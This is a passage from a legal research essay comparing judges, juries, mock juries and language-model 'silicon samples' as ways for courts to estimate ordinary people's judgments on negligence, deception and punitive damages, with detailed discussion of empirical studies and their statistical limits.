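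Both studies took place before 1987, when federal guidelines began to limit judges' choices, and neither asked about public opinion. A judge might be erratic about prison terms, where the law then gave little guidance, but steadier about what shoppers think. The studies do establish that shared training does not make judges react alike to the same facts. The insurance experiment is more relevant but much smaller. Of the 33 judges who read the same sandblasting story, 4 said it described pollution, 20 said it did not, and 9 couldn't decide.

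### The case for judges

Judges do seem able to set their politics aside when a task is clearly legal. In *Ideology or Situation Sense?* (2016), which Temple Law School's *David A. Hoffman* page summarises, Kahan, Hoffman and others tested 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. Both groups divided along cultural lines over climate change and legalising marijuana. When the researchers gave them problems of statutory interpretation, the public's answers still followed their cultural values, but the judges' answers did not. Lawyers resembled the judges, while law students were only modestly less biased than the public. (Federal judges did less well in a mock war-crimes appeal, where a sympathetic defendant influenced them more than precedent did.)

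This is good evidence against the charge that judges simply decide cases according to their politics. It also weakens Kahan and colleagues' explanation of *Scott*, though interpreting a statute is a different task from watching a chase. It does not show that judges know what ordinary people think. If anything, it shows that legal training makes judges respond differently from the public. That helps them decide what the law requires, but it can be a handicap when a legal test depends on how an untrained person would react.

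Defenders of judges can also say that some legal tests are normative, so a judge who departs from lay opinion has made no error. The *Becerra* court could have held that it is unreasonable to expect a soft drink to make anyone thinner, however many people expect it. It did say that a label is not deceptive just because some consumers read it unreasonably. But it supported its conclusion with dictionaries, which record how people use words, not how they should. The defence is even weaker for ordinary meaning because, as Tobia points out, people who want courts to follow ordinary meaning usually describe it as a fact about how the public would understand a text. A judge who means that people should not have been misled ought to say so in the opinion, because readers can't otherwise tell whether a survey would matter.

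A stronger point in judges' favour is that they give reasons and other judges can correct them. Anyone can read *Becerra*, see that it depends on shoppers taking "diet" as a comparison, and test that by asking shoppers. Appeals also bring in more judges. If three appeal judges made independent guesses, averaging them would cut the noise by about 40%, but it would not remove any bias that comes from their shared background and training. Solan and colleagues suggest that when members of a panel initially read a clause in different ways, they should treat the disagreement as evidence that the clause is ambiguous, however confident each of them feels.

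Some courts admit that judges may guess wrong about ordinary people. In *Koehn v. Delta Outsource Group* (2019), a debt collector sent a letter stating the "current balance" of a debt, and the debtor argued that the phrase falsely implied that the balance might grow. The law on debt collection protects unsophisticated consumers, and the federal appeals court in Chicago doubted that judges are good proxies for them. It still upheld the dismissal of the case without any evidence of how such consumers would read the letter, because it thought that only an ingenious misreading could make the phrase misleading. The court may well be right. A lawyer looking for a claim can find meanings that would never occur to a debtor, and rejecting such claims early saves the cost of a survey. But the judges were lawyers too, and they relied only on their own reading to decide which meanings would occur to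 a debtor.

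## Juries as samples of the community

When the law does not leave a question to the judge's own reading, courts usually get lay judgment from a jury. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, describe the conventional view that jurors are a sample of the community and estimate how it feels. Even a random sample of 12 people would give only a rough estimate, and a real jury is not a random sample. Jurors also hear arguments and talk to each other before they answer.

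### From the source list to the jury box

American courts summon jurors at random from a source list, often of local registered voters and licensed drivers. The list leaves out people who neither vote nor drive, and summonses sent to old addresses don't reach the people who have moved. Both problems mainly exclude the young and the poor. Jurors must also be adult citizens, so the teenagers who watched PepsiCo's commercial could not have served on a jury in John Leonard's case, and foreign nationals who buy a product cannot serve in a case about its misleading label.

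Some people ignore a jury summons. Judges excuse others who would suffer hardship, such as a parent without childcare or a self-employed builder who would lose a week's income. Their absence biases the jury only if they would have answered differently from those who serve, which depends on the question.

The judge and lawyers then question those who remain. The judge removes anyone who seems unable to be fair, and in most American courts each side may also remove a few people without giving a reason. These removals are called peremptory challenges. If each side removes the people most hostile to it, the jury loses both ends of the range of opinion. Juries then differ less from one another, but they also represent fewer of the public's views. If one side is better at spotting its opponents, the jury's average opinion also shifts toward that side. Since 1986 the US Supreme Court has barred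 prosecutors from removing jurors because of their race, and it later extended the ban to other lawyers. The ban is hard to enforce because a lawyer who removes a juror for that reason can usually give a different one. England abolished peremptory challenges in 1988, and Arizona did so in 2022.

Chance alone can change a jury enough to affect verdicts. Arbel cites the best-known evidence, *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* by Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2012), who studied more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010. They compared the pools of roughly 27 people from which juries were chosen, because the mix of residents who turned up on a given day was close to random, while the seated juries also reflected the lawyers' choices. When the pool had no Black members, juries convicted 81% of Black defendants and 66% of white defendants, a gap that Anwar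 and colleagues estimate at 16 percentage points. When the pool had at least one Black member, juries convicted 71% of Black defendants and 73% of white defendants.

A Black defendant's chance of conviction therefore depended partly on who else the court had summoned that day. Even perfectly random selection would not prevent this, because in a county where 4% of eligible residents are Black, a third of random pools of 27 would have no Black members. It is less clear how one or two Black members of a pool could change so many verdicts. They may have served and persuaded other jurors, or the prosecution may have used up challenges on them, leaving a different set of white jurors.

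### What jurors hear

Jurors hear only the evidence that the parties present and the judge allows. In some cases this makes them less like the people whose views they are supposed to represent. A shopper glances at a label for a few seconds, while a juror may spend a week listening to experts argue about it. By then the juror knows every disputed reading of the label, so a survey respondent seeing it for the first time is probably closer to an ordinary shopper.

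Lawyers can influence the answer in other ways. Sunstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which mock jurors (research participants whose verdicts have no legal effect) awarded more money when the plaintiff came from their own community. The amount the plaintiff demanded also affected the award.

At the end of the trial, the judge instructs the jury on the law. If jurors understand the instructions, they should reduce noise by giving every jury the same test. Instructions help less when the test is vague, as it notoriously is for punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. In a 1996 case from Alabama, Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the state's standards were so open-ended that they risked "arbitrary results".

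### Deliberation and the decision rule

Discussion can correct some mistakes. If one juror in the wet floor case missed the testimony that the water had been there for ten minutes, another probably heard it. Survey respondents answer alone, often in seconds, so nobody corrects them. But discussion can't supply the views of people who are not on the jury. It also makes jurors' answers depend on one another, so the final votes of 12 jurors contain less information about the public than the separate answers of 12 strangers.

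American juries must reach a unanimous verdict in trials for serious crimes. If 95% of the public would convict on the evidence, only 54% of random juries of 12 would be unanimous before they started talking. If 60% would convict, the figure falls to about one jury in 450. So in nearly every unanimous verdict on a divisive question, some jurors changed their votes, either because others persuaded them or because they wanted to go home.

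Smaller juries reach agreement more easily, partly because they are less likely to include anyone from a minority. A random jury of 12 would almost certainly include at least one of the 26% who thought the officer's use of force in the Georgia car chase was unjustified. A jury of six, the size that Florida uses for most felonies, would have an 84% chance of including one.

### Agreement about outrage, disagreement about dollars

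Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages* describes two identical cases against the carmaker BMW, argued in the same Alabama court before the same judge. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none. The buyer who won the $4 million had discovered that his new car had been repainted, and his compensation was only $4,000. Alabama's supreme court halved the punitive award. The US Supreme Court then found the remaining $2 million grossly excessive, in the case in which Breyer wrote his opinion.

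Such differences could arise because jurors disagree about how badly a company behaved, or because they agree but cannot turn their opinion into a sum of money. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, tried to separate these explanations. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each ten short cases in which a company had injured a customer. They varied the size of the company and the harm to produce 28 versions, all of which set compensation at $200,000. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was on a scale from 0 to 6. Another rated, on the same scale, how severely it should be punished, and a third named a sum in punitive damages.

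People of different sexes, races, ages, incomes and levels of education ranked the cases almost identically for punishment. The average ratings of any two groups had a correlation of at least 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. Women were slightly more severe than men. Individuals within each group still disagreed. Sunstein and colleagues warn that groups might differ more over subjects such as civil rights. For ordinary product injuries, though, a jury with too few young or poor members would probably rank cases much as a more representative one would.

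The researchers then formed simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random and taking the median as the verdict. Across the 28 cases, the verdicts of different sets of juries had a correlation of 0.87 for outrage and 0.89 for punishment, but only 0.42 for dollars. For the case with the highest punishment ratings, 95% of the simulated awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million. Increasing the juries to 30 people raised the correlation for dollars to 0.80, still below the 12-person correlations for outrage and punishment.

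The 0-to-6 scale has a description at each end, which gives people a rough idea of what a 5 means. The dollar scale starts at zero but has no upper limit or reference point. Psychologists face the same problem when they ask people to rate the loudness of sounds numerically, and they usually solve it by providing a modulus, a reference sound with a fixed value. Without one, listeners invent their own. One may rate two tones 200 and 500, while another rates them 10 and 25. Both think the second tone is 2.5 times as loud as the first, but their numbers differ by a factor of 20.

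Jurors who set punitive damages have no modulus either. In simplified form, a juror's award is the severity of the conduct, s, multiplied by that juror's personal modulus, m:

award = m × s, so log(award) = log(m) + log(s)

Two jurors who agree completely about s can still name very different sums. Variation in m is a form of level noise. A researcher who gives each person several cases can detect and correct for it, but a court gives each jury only one case. The error in dollars also grows with the award. Two jurors whose moduli differ by a factor of 20 might award $5,000 and $100,000 in a minor case, then $500,000 and $10 million in a serious one.

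### How discussion changed the awards

The simulated juries did not discuss their cases. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman studied the effect of discussion in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, assembling 3,048 people in Phoenix, Arizona, into 509 mock juries, nearly all with six members. Each person watched one of 15 injury cases on video and wrote down a private judgment. The jury then had 30 minutes to agree unanimously on either a punishment rating from 0 to 8 or a dollar award, and then repeated the process with the other scale. The table compares private and jury answers for five of the cases.

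| Case | Average rating, individuals | Average rating, juries | Median award, individuals | Median award, juries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaman injured by molten sulphur | 5.52 | 5.83 | $1,500,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Child who swallowed allergy medicine | 5.15 | 5.28 | $1,000,000 | $4,000,000 |
| Driver hit by a train at a crossing | 4.05 | 4.18 | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Secretary made ill by a computer monitor | 2.56 | 1.93 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
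| Shopper hurt on an escalator | 1.36 | 1.13 | $0 | $0 |

Discussion made high ratings higher and low ratings lower, a pattern that psychologists call group polarization. One explanation is that a group leaning towards severity produces more arguments for severity, and another is that members adjust their views to compare well with the rest of the group. Dollar awards rose sharply in the serious cases but could not fall below zero in the mild ones. In at least a fifth of the juries, the award matched or exceeded what the most severe member had privately wanted. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, the published version of the study, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) attribute the rise in awards to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award tend to be more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

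The juries' awards had a standard deviation of $14.1 million, compared with $2.7 million for the median private award in each jury. Most of the increase occurred because the juries' awards were higher, and amounts on a scale with no upper limit vary more as their average rises. Differences between the cases explained 53% of the variation in juries' punishment ratings but only 10% of the variation in their dollar awards. When the researchers took logarithms of the awards, the 10% rose to 54%. The dollar awards still reflected the juries' shared sense of which cases were worse, but a few enormous awards had obscured it.

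Even the juries' ratings were noisier than they needed to be. Differences between the cases explained 34% of the variation in individuals' private ratings and 53% of the variation in the ratings that juries reached after discussion. If each jury had instead averaged its six members' private ratings, the figure should have been about 76%.

Schkade and colleagues acknowledge that the larger awards juries gave after discussion might be better, since there is no agreed measure of the right amount. Discussion biased the awards only if the aim is to learn what people think before they talk. Someone who wants the community's considered view could prefer the juries' awards, but would have to explain why considered views should vary so much from one jury to the next.

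The oil company Exxon, then appealing a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* spill, helped pay for both studies. Actual awards may also be more predictable than these experiments suggest. Theodore Eisenberg and others found that the logarithm of real punitive awards can be predicted fairly well from the facts of the case, including the amount of compensation, which the experiments held constant. Sunstein and colleagues accept this finding but reply that companies pay in dollars, and a close fit on a logarithmic scale can still leave large differences in dollars.

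### Judges and juries at the same trials

Juries look much more consistent when they only have to choose between two verdicts. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges to report on criminal trials over which they had presided and to say how they would have decided without a jury. The judges covered 3,576 trials, according to *The Hung Jury*, and *Jury Decision Making*, a review of jury research, puts their agreement with the juries at 78%. Both would have convicted in 64% of the trials and acquitted in 14%. The judge alone would have convicted in 19%, and the jury alone in 3%. (These figures count each jury that failed to agree as half a conviction and half an acquittal.)

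The judges and juries agreed in 78% of cases, but much of that agreement could be expected by chance because both favored conviction in most cases. The judges would have convicted 83% of defendants, and the juries convicted 67%. If both had decided independently at random at those rates, they would have agreed 61% of the time.

A judge and jury can also agree and both be wrong. In the 22% of trials where they disagreed, one was right and the other wrong, so their average accuracy could not have exceeded 89%. If they erred equally often and independently, each was right about 87% of the time. But they watched the same witnesses and heard the same lawyers, so their errors may not have been independent. If convincing but mistaken witnesses misled both of them in 10% of all trials, they would still agree 78% of the time, though their average accuracy would be at most 79%.

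Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (*Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, 2005) repeated part of the study nearly fifty years later with more than 300 trials in four places, and found essentially the same rate of agreement between judges and juries. When the evidence was of middling strength, as rated by either judges or jurors, judges were more likely than juries to convict. Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that judges need less evidence to convict than juries do.

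Kalven and Zeisel argued instead that when the evidence is close, jurors feel free to act on values that the law does not recognise. Farrell and Givelber (2010) call this liberation in *Liberation Reconsidered*. Under either explanation, ordinary people's views differ from judges' mainly in close cases. Most of the agreement between judges and juries probably comes from trials where the evidence left little room for anyone's values to affect the verdict. The question in those trials is usually whether the defendant did it, so a judge could match juries there and still misjudge what ordinary people consider reasonable.

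*Jury Research in America* reports that judges and juries also agreed in 78% of civil trials, but that their disagreements did not favour one side. Kalven and Zeisel had assumed that if juries disagreed with judges only because they misunderstood the evidence, the disagreements would have no pattern. On that assumption, misunderstanding alone cannot explain why criminal juries were more lenient than judges. The civil disagreements had no such pattern, so they could be noise, from the judges as well as the juries.

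### Why verdicts make poor records of opinion

Even if every jury perfectly represented its community, a collection of verdicts would be a poor guide to ordinary people's judgment. Only about one in a hundred civil cases in American federal courts reaches trial. Judges dismiss some of the rest, and the parties settle many others, usually when they expect similar verdicts. The cases that reach trial tend to be unusually uncertain. Someone who studied only verdicts would learn little about conduct that nearly everyone considers careless, because defendants tend to settle those cases.

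Each verdict also combines the jury's answers to several questions. If a jury finds for the shopkeeper, its members may have thought that ten minutes was a reasonable time to leave a floor wet, that the customer wasn't looking where she was going, or that she had exaggerated her injury. American juries seldom give reasons, and evidence rules generally prevent jurors from testifying later about what they said to each other. The verdict doesn't show how the jurors divided at first, either. A later court hearing another wet-floor case therefore can't tell whether the first jury thought ten minutes was reasonable.

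### Measuring opinion and deciding cases

If a jury's only purpose were to measure community opinion, courts could easily improve it. Sunstein and colleagues suggest a method they call "predictable populism", in which jurors rate how severely to punish a defendant and a formula based on a survey of the whole population converts the rating into dollars. In their Texas data, the punishment ratings of 12 people predicted the wider group's median dollar awards better (a correlation of 0.77) than the dollar awards of 12 people did (0.69). The same reasoning would justify replacing the jury with a survey of 400 people.

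But a jury also has the authority to decide the case. In *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968), which Farrell and Givelber quote, the US Supreme Court explained that criminal defendants have a right to a jury to protect them from oppression by the government. A defendant may prefer a jury's common sense to the "more tutored but perhaps less sympathetic reaction of the single judge". An American jury can acquit someone whom nearly everyone else would convict, and no court can reverse the acquittal. Such a verdict would be an error if the jury's only role were to estimate public opinion, but it may be a proper use of the jury's power to check the government.

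Unlike survey respondents, jurors also hear the evidence in full, swear an oath and take responsibility for what happens to the people in front of them. A survey therefore would not gain a jury's authority by estimating public opinion more accurately. This distinction between accuracy and authority matters most in cases without a jury, where the judge still needs an estimate of lay judgment and using one cannot displace a jury's authority. Later sections discuss how the right to a human jury limits other methods.

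### Mock juries

Researchers would learn most by listening to real deliberations. Members of the Chicago Jury Project, the research programme behind Kalven and Zeisel's book, recorded several in a federal court in 1955. *Jury Decision Making* reports that the recordings caused intense protest, after which the federal government and most states banned access to jury rooms. Researchers turned to mock juries instead.

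A mock jury lets researchers put the same case to many groups and change one fact at a time. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical modern experiment, published by Fraser and others in 2023. Mock jurors considered a sexual assault case in which the researchers varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of accusers, and whether the complaint came after 5, 20 or 35 years. Overall, 49% of the jurors voted guilty. Jurors were more likely to vote guilty when there were five allegations rather than one, and when the defendant was white rather than Black. The defendant's social status and the length of the delay had no robust effect.

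The result for race contrasts with the Florida trials, where juries from all-white pools convicted Black defendants more often. The studies involved different crimes and people, so they do not contradict each other. But mock jurors have nothing at stake, and some may notice that an experiment concerns race and try to appear unprejudiced. Many also decide alone after reading a short summary. Their answers show how individual opinions are distributed, which is useful for estimating lay judgment, but they do not reflect the effect of deliberation, which changed the awards in Phoenix.

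Lawyers use mock juries to rehearse important cases. Arbel collects industry estimates of the cost, which range from a few thousand dollars for a basic exercise to $60,000 for a full mock trial. Mock juries are too small to measure opinion precisely. On an evenly divided question, three mock juries of 12 have a standard error of about 8 points even if the participants are a random sample, more than three times that of a random survey of 400 people. Lawyers pay mainly to hear people argue about the case and explain which evidence persuaded them. Few people with small claims can afford a mock jury, and judges have no routine way to commission one when they decide what a reasonable juror could think.

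## How a language model is made to answer as an ordinary person

Anyone who can't commission a mock jury can ask a language model what ordinary people would think. To simulate a group of participants, researchers give the model a case, usually tell it to answer as a particular kind of person, and run it many times, treating each run as one participant. Social scientists call this silicon sampling when the answers replace a survey.

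### From a story to a number

Arbel's rerun of one of Jaeger's negligence experiments illustrates the usual method. Jaeger had written vignettes, or short stories, about accidents and varied two facts: whether 90% or 10% of people take a precaution, and whether that precaution is cheap or expensive. Arbel gave all four combinations to seven models, including GPT-5 Chat, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

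Half of the runs began with a persona prompt, which tells the model whom to imitate. In the other half, the model answered as its usual helpful assistant. One of Arbel's sample personas is Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic woman with a high-school education who owns her home and leans Democrat. The prompt also gives her an IQ of 102 and a "warm, compassionate, and responsible style".

Arbel's software put each question in a fresh session, with no access to the others. The model judged whether the person in the story had been negligent and rated its confidence, and the software combined the two answers into one score on a 21-point scale. Seven models, 99 personas, four versions of the story and two kinds of prompt produced 5,544 responses, of which only 15 were unusable. Arbel then compared the average scores for each version of the story.

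If each person in a human experiment reads only one version, the groups may differ by chance. If each person reads all four, as Jaeger's participants did, earlier answers may influence later ones. A model that doesn't retain its earlier answers can avoid both problems by answering all four versions as the same persona, Mary Alvarez. In an experiment on consent, Arbel instead assigned each persona at random to one of two stories, as in a medical trial.

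The researcher must also set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. A model gives every possible next word a probability. At a temperature of 1 it picks words with exactly those probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the likeliest. Suppose the model must say whether the shopkeeper who left a floor wet was unreasonable, and it gives "yes" a probability of q. At temperature T, the share of sessions that answer "yes" is:

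q^(1/T) / (q^(1/T) + (1−q)^(1/T))

| Temperature, when q = 0.6 | Sessions that answer "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 57% |

The same model can produce anything from a modest majority to unanimity, depending on the temperature and the personas. Disagreement between sessions is therefore not a direct measure of disagreement among the public. Extreme temperatures can also make the answers useless. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) found that some models gave every simulated participant the same score at a temperature of 0, and that some wrote nonsense at 1.5.

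### Why it might work, and what gets in the way

Developers train models on text full of everyday arguments about careless drivers, sneaky fees and broken promises. Arbel thinks this training gives models a "majoritarian bent", because it favours common patterns over rare ones. This helps if a court wants to know what most people think, but a model that leans towards the most common answer will overstate how many people hold that view.

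Arbel also argues that models must learn general patterns because they cannot store everything in their training text. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion adjustable numbers, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words, or more than 200 for each number. The model cannot have memorised all of that text, but it could still have memorised a particular article, especially one that many others quote.

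The training text also includes judgments and legal textbooks. A model asked whether a reasonable person would have taken the Pepsi commercial seriously may repeat Judge Wood's answer. The wording of a question may also hint at the answer the questioner wants, and the model may give that answer.

Developers then train chatbots to be polite, cautious and accurate, which ordinary people often are not. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in 19 new studies by comparing people's answers with those of their digital twins, which are simulations of particular people. The twins matched people less well when one answer was more socially acceptable than the others. On questions with a correct answer, the twins tended to answer correctly every time. This is a serious weakness in cases about misleading advertising, which may depend on how many shoppers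 are misled.

Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast when they tested eight models. On questions about social opinions, the best model's answers were about as informative as those of 58 human respondents. When the models simulated children answering school mathematics questions, no model's answers were as informative as those of many more than 20 respondents.

Finally, a model's training stops at a certain date, while public opinion keeps changing. Arbel questions whether courts should judge negligence today with a model trained before the #MeToo movement or the pandemic. Surveys go out of date too. When the Federal Trade Commission reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a survey that was about 25 years old.

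### Arbel's silicon trial

Arbel designed the silicon randomized controlled trial to deal with two of these problems, the model's recall of legal texts and its guesses about what the questioner wants. The researcher asks each question in a separate session and compares answers between versions of a story instead of relying on any single score. Personas add variety and steer the model away from its usual expert voice.

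If a model sees the cheap precaution and the expensive one in the same session, it can infer that cost is supposed to matter and adjust its answers. Showing it only one version per session prevents this. But a single version can still contain a hint. For example, telling the model that 90% of people take a precaution suggests that the figure is important, as it would to a human participant. Arbel accepts that the method may not remove all such effects.

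Comparing versions removes any error that is the same in both. Suppose a model's score is related to people's average score like this:

model's score = a + k × people's score

If a model's score for a story equals a plus k times the score people give it, subtracting one version's score from the other's removes a but leaves k. For example, if people give two versions scores of 4 and 6, a model with a = 1 and k = 2 gives them 9 and 13, which gets the direction of the effect right but doubles its size. Arbel therefore treats a model as aligned with people if its answers move in the same direction as theirs, whether or not they move as far.

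### Thousands of sessions, one model

Arbel describes thousands of independent sessions as thousands of independent experimental subjects. None can influence another, but they all share one model's bias.

Using several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Let b be the error that all models share, τ the typical size of each model's additional error, and σ the scatter between sessions of one model. With M models and K sessions of each, the typical error of the overall average is:

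√(b² + τ²/M + σ²/(MK))

Suppose b is 6 percentage points, τ is 8 and σ is 50, and a researcher runs eight models 1,000 times each. The typical error is 6.7 points, and nearly all of it comes from the models themselves. Running ten times as many sessions would reduce it by only about 0.02 points. A researcher who treated the 8,000 answers as coming from 8,000 people would report a standard error of about half a point.

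The same mistake can make an experiment look far more conclusive than it is. Jaeger had 99 participants. In Arbel's version with language models, the p-value for the effect of common practice (the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference) has 200 zeros after the decimal point. The models clearly respond to what other people do, but only the comparison with Jaeger's participants can show whether people respond in the same way.

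Arbel also counts models instead of sessions, which is a better test. In the consent experiment, seven of eight models moved in the same direction as people. If each model were equally likely to move either way, at least seven would match people only 3.5% of the time. This calculation assumes the models are independent, but Bang and colleagues found that models make largely the same mistakes on opinion polls.

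### Recalling a published experiment

Legal textbooks emphasise whether a precaution was worth its cost. Arbel's models gave more weight to common practice, as Jaeger's participants had, and Arbel takes this as evidence that the models learned from everyday talk rather than from legal doctrine. But the models could also have picked up this weighting from Jaeger's article, which appeared in 2021, years before they were released. The other two studies Arbel reran date from 2020, so they also predate the models.

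Comparing versions of a story does not solve this problem. A model that had learned Jaeger's finding could apply it separately in every session, giving a higher negligence score whenever a story described a common precaution. Recalling the finding would then produce the difference the researcher is measuring. Arbel acknowledges that the method cannot completely rule this out.

Researchers can test for some kinds of recall. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes giving a model the first few words of a published test question. A model that completes the question exactly has probably memorised it, but this test detects only word-for-word memory. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a test that could detect memory of a result. Researchers gave a model a study's reference and main claim, without the data, and asked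 for the size of the effect. They flagged the study as potentially contaminated if the answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure. Researchers could try this with Jaeger's article, although a model might have memorised the direction of an effect but not its size, which this test would miss.

A safer approach is to use new stories and collect new human answers to them, but researchers rarely do this. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which, by Hewitt and colleagues, compared models with people on new scenarios. Cummins reports that in that study the model GPT-4 predicted 476 effects from 70 American survey experiments with a correlation of 0.85. It did at least as well as human forecasters, though it tended to overestimate the size of the effects.

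People tend to keep whichever option a form has already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng and colleagues found that the digital twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but failed to reproduce one in a new experiment. If the twins had learned how people behave, rather than what psychologists have reported, they should have shown the effect in both.

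### What a persona adds

Silicon sampling has relied on personas from the start. Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "silicon samples" in 2023. In one of their studies, they gave GPT-3, an early model, all but one of a real person's answers to a 2016 American election survey and had it predict the missing one. Relationships between answers, such as that between churchgoing and voting, were similar to those in the real survey. Bisbee and colleagues were more cautious the following year. According to Arbel's summary, the model in their study gave answers to eleven questions that were close to the public's overall, but it reproduced the distribution of opinions poorly, and its answers depended on the prompt.

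*SimBench* (2025) combined 20 datasets to compare 45 models and found that even the best had limited ability to simulate people. Larger models did better. The additional training that makes models helpful tended to make them worse at simulating diverse opinions. Models also had more difficulty simulating specific demographic groups, which matters because courts may need to know about a particular group, such as teenagers or people in debt.

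Language models contain information about how groups differ. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, after seeing a few examples, got the direction of group differences right 83% and 81% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics.

Predicting an individual's answers is harder. Peng and colleagues built their twins from each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They used Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate these people in the latest version of the study. The table compares the results. Peng and colleagues' score measures how close a twin's answer is to the real person's, where 1 is a perfect match.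 Park and colleagues counted how often the model chose the same answer as the person on the General Social Survey.

| Information in the prompt | Peng and colleagues: closeness | Park and colleagues: same answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 35% |
| No personal information | 0.734 | – |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 0.748 | 69.3% |
| Interview | – | 69.4% |
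| Interview and survey answers | – | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | – | 79.5% |

Demographics added little in both studies. In Park and colleagues' study, simulations given a participant's demographics agreed with that person's answers 61% of the time, while choosing the most common answer to every question would have matched 59.3% of the time. The demographic simulations agreed more often (75%) with a simulation that had no personal information. A persona like Mary Alvarez may therefore change the model's tone more than the substance of its answers.

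The studies differ on whether richer information about a person helps a model predict that person's answers, probably partly because Park and colleagues tested familiar survey topics, while Peng and colleagues tested many new ones. Park and colleagues dropped survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but interviewees had still stated the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions, and had given a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. Interviews did not help predict what people would do in games played for real money.

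A court usually needs the average answer rather than each person's. Peng and colleagues' twins missed the human average by 0.352 standard deviations. By the break-even formula, that makes them about as accurate as a sample of eight respondents, though Peng and colleagues put the figure at about ten. Park and colleagues' demographic simulations missed by 0.31 standard deviations, equivalent to a sample of about 10 respondents. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced the error to 0.16, equivalent to about 39.

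But this improvement required interviewing 1,052 real people, whom Park and colleagues paid $60 each, or about $63,000 in total. A court with access to those people could ask them about the wet floor directly. The expense makes more sense if researchers can reuse the interviews for many later questions whose answers are fairly close to something the participants discussed.

### How the settings change the answer

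A researcher has to choose a model, a temperature, the amount of personal detail and the format of the questions. Cummins tested how much these choices matter by using 252 combinations of them to simulate the correlation between belief in a just world and racial preference in a group of 85 people. The real correlation was 0.26, and the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One combination, using GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24, but raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18.

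The small human sample makes these results look worse than they are. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into two random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulations' typical error was slightly larger, at 0.26.

Cummins's second experiment is stronger evidence because it used 500 people. It repeated Argyle and colleagues' election study with 66 combinations of settings, 53 of which gave enough usable answers. Across those 53, the correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 in the original study. A researcher who tried only one combination could have concluded that the method worked well or hardly worked, depending on which one they chose.

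No combination of settings was reliably best. GPT-3.5 with full personal details and a temperature of 1.5 ranked first in the election study but did worse than nearly three-quarters of the combinations in the first experiment. Cummins also chose the best settings using half of the people and tested them on the other half. This worked in the election study. In the first experiment, the chosen settings matched the first half almost perfectly, but in the second half they gave a correlation of −0.02 when the true correlation was 0.36.

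Most of these choices are defensible, so a party to a lawsuit could try hundreds of combinations and present the one that helped its case. Parties can already withhold an unfavourable survey, but few could afford to commission hundreds of them. Cummins recommends that researchers decide in advance which human data to use for comparison and what counts as success, then report the results for every plausible combination of settings. If a shopkeeper's lawyer did this, the court could see whether the model's answer favoured the shopkeeper under most settings or only under the ones the lawyer preferred.

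## Whether models change their answers when people do

Arbel reran three published studies of lay judgment, on negligence, consent and hidden fees. In the negligence and consent studies, the original researchers changed a fact in a story and measured how far people's answers moved. A model that misjudges how careless people think a company is could still be useful to a court if its answers rise and fall with theirs. The fees study did not vary the facts, and Arbel used it to see whether models answer more like laypeople or lawyers.

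### Common practice and cost

Jaeger's 99 participants each acted as a juror in four negligence cases against companies. In one case, a transport company had bought ordinary chemical trucks, and a man suffered burns in a crash that trucks with reinforced sides would have prevented. Jaeger told participants that either 10% or 90% of companies in that position would have bought the reinforced trucks. Those trucks would have saved society an expected $50,000 and cost either $25,000 or $75,000 extra. Under the Hand formula, the company was negligent at the lower price but not at the higher one.

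Each score combined a juror's verdict with their confidence in it, which they rated from 0 to 10. Scores ran from 0 (certainly not negligent) to 21 (certainly negligent). The average was 15.3 when the precaution was common and 10.3 when it was rare, a difference of 4.98 points. The share of negligence verdicts was also higher when the precaution was common, at 77% compared with 49%. Cost changed the average score by only 1.1 points, which could be chance (p = 0.134).

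Individual participants varied a lot around these averages. Nineteen of the 99 found against the company whenever the precaution was common and never when it was rare. Only five based their verdicts that strictly on cost, and about six would be expected to do so by chance. When the precaution was both rare and too expensive to be worthwhile, 42% of participants still found the company negligent.

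When the seven models in Arbel's study answered as personas, their negligence scores shifted in the same direction as people's but much further, by 9.71 points for common practice and 4.41 for cost. All seven gave higher scores when the precaution was common, and all except Gemini 2.5 Pro gave practice more weight than cost, as people did.

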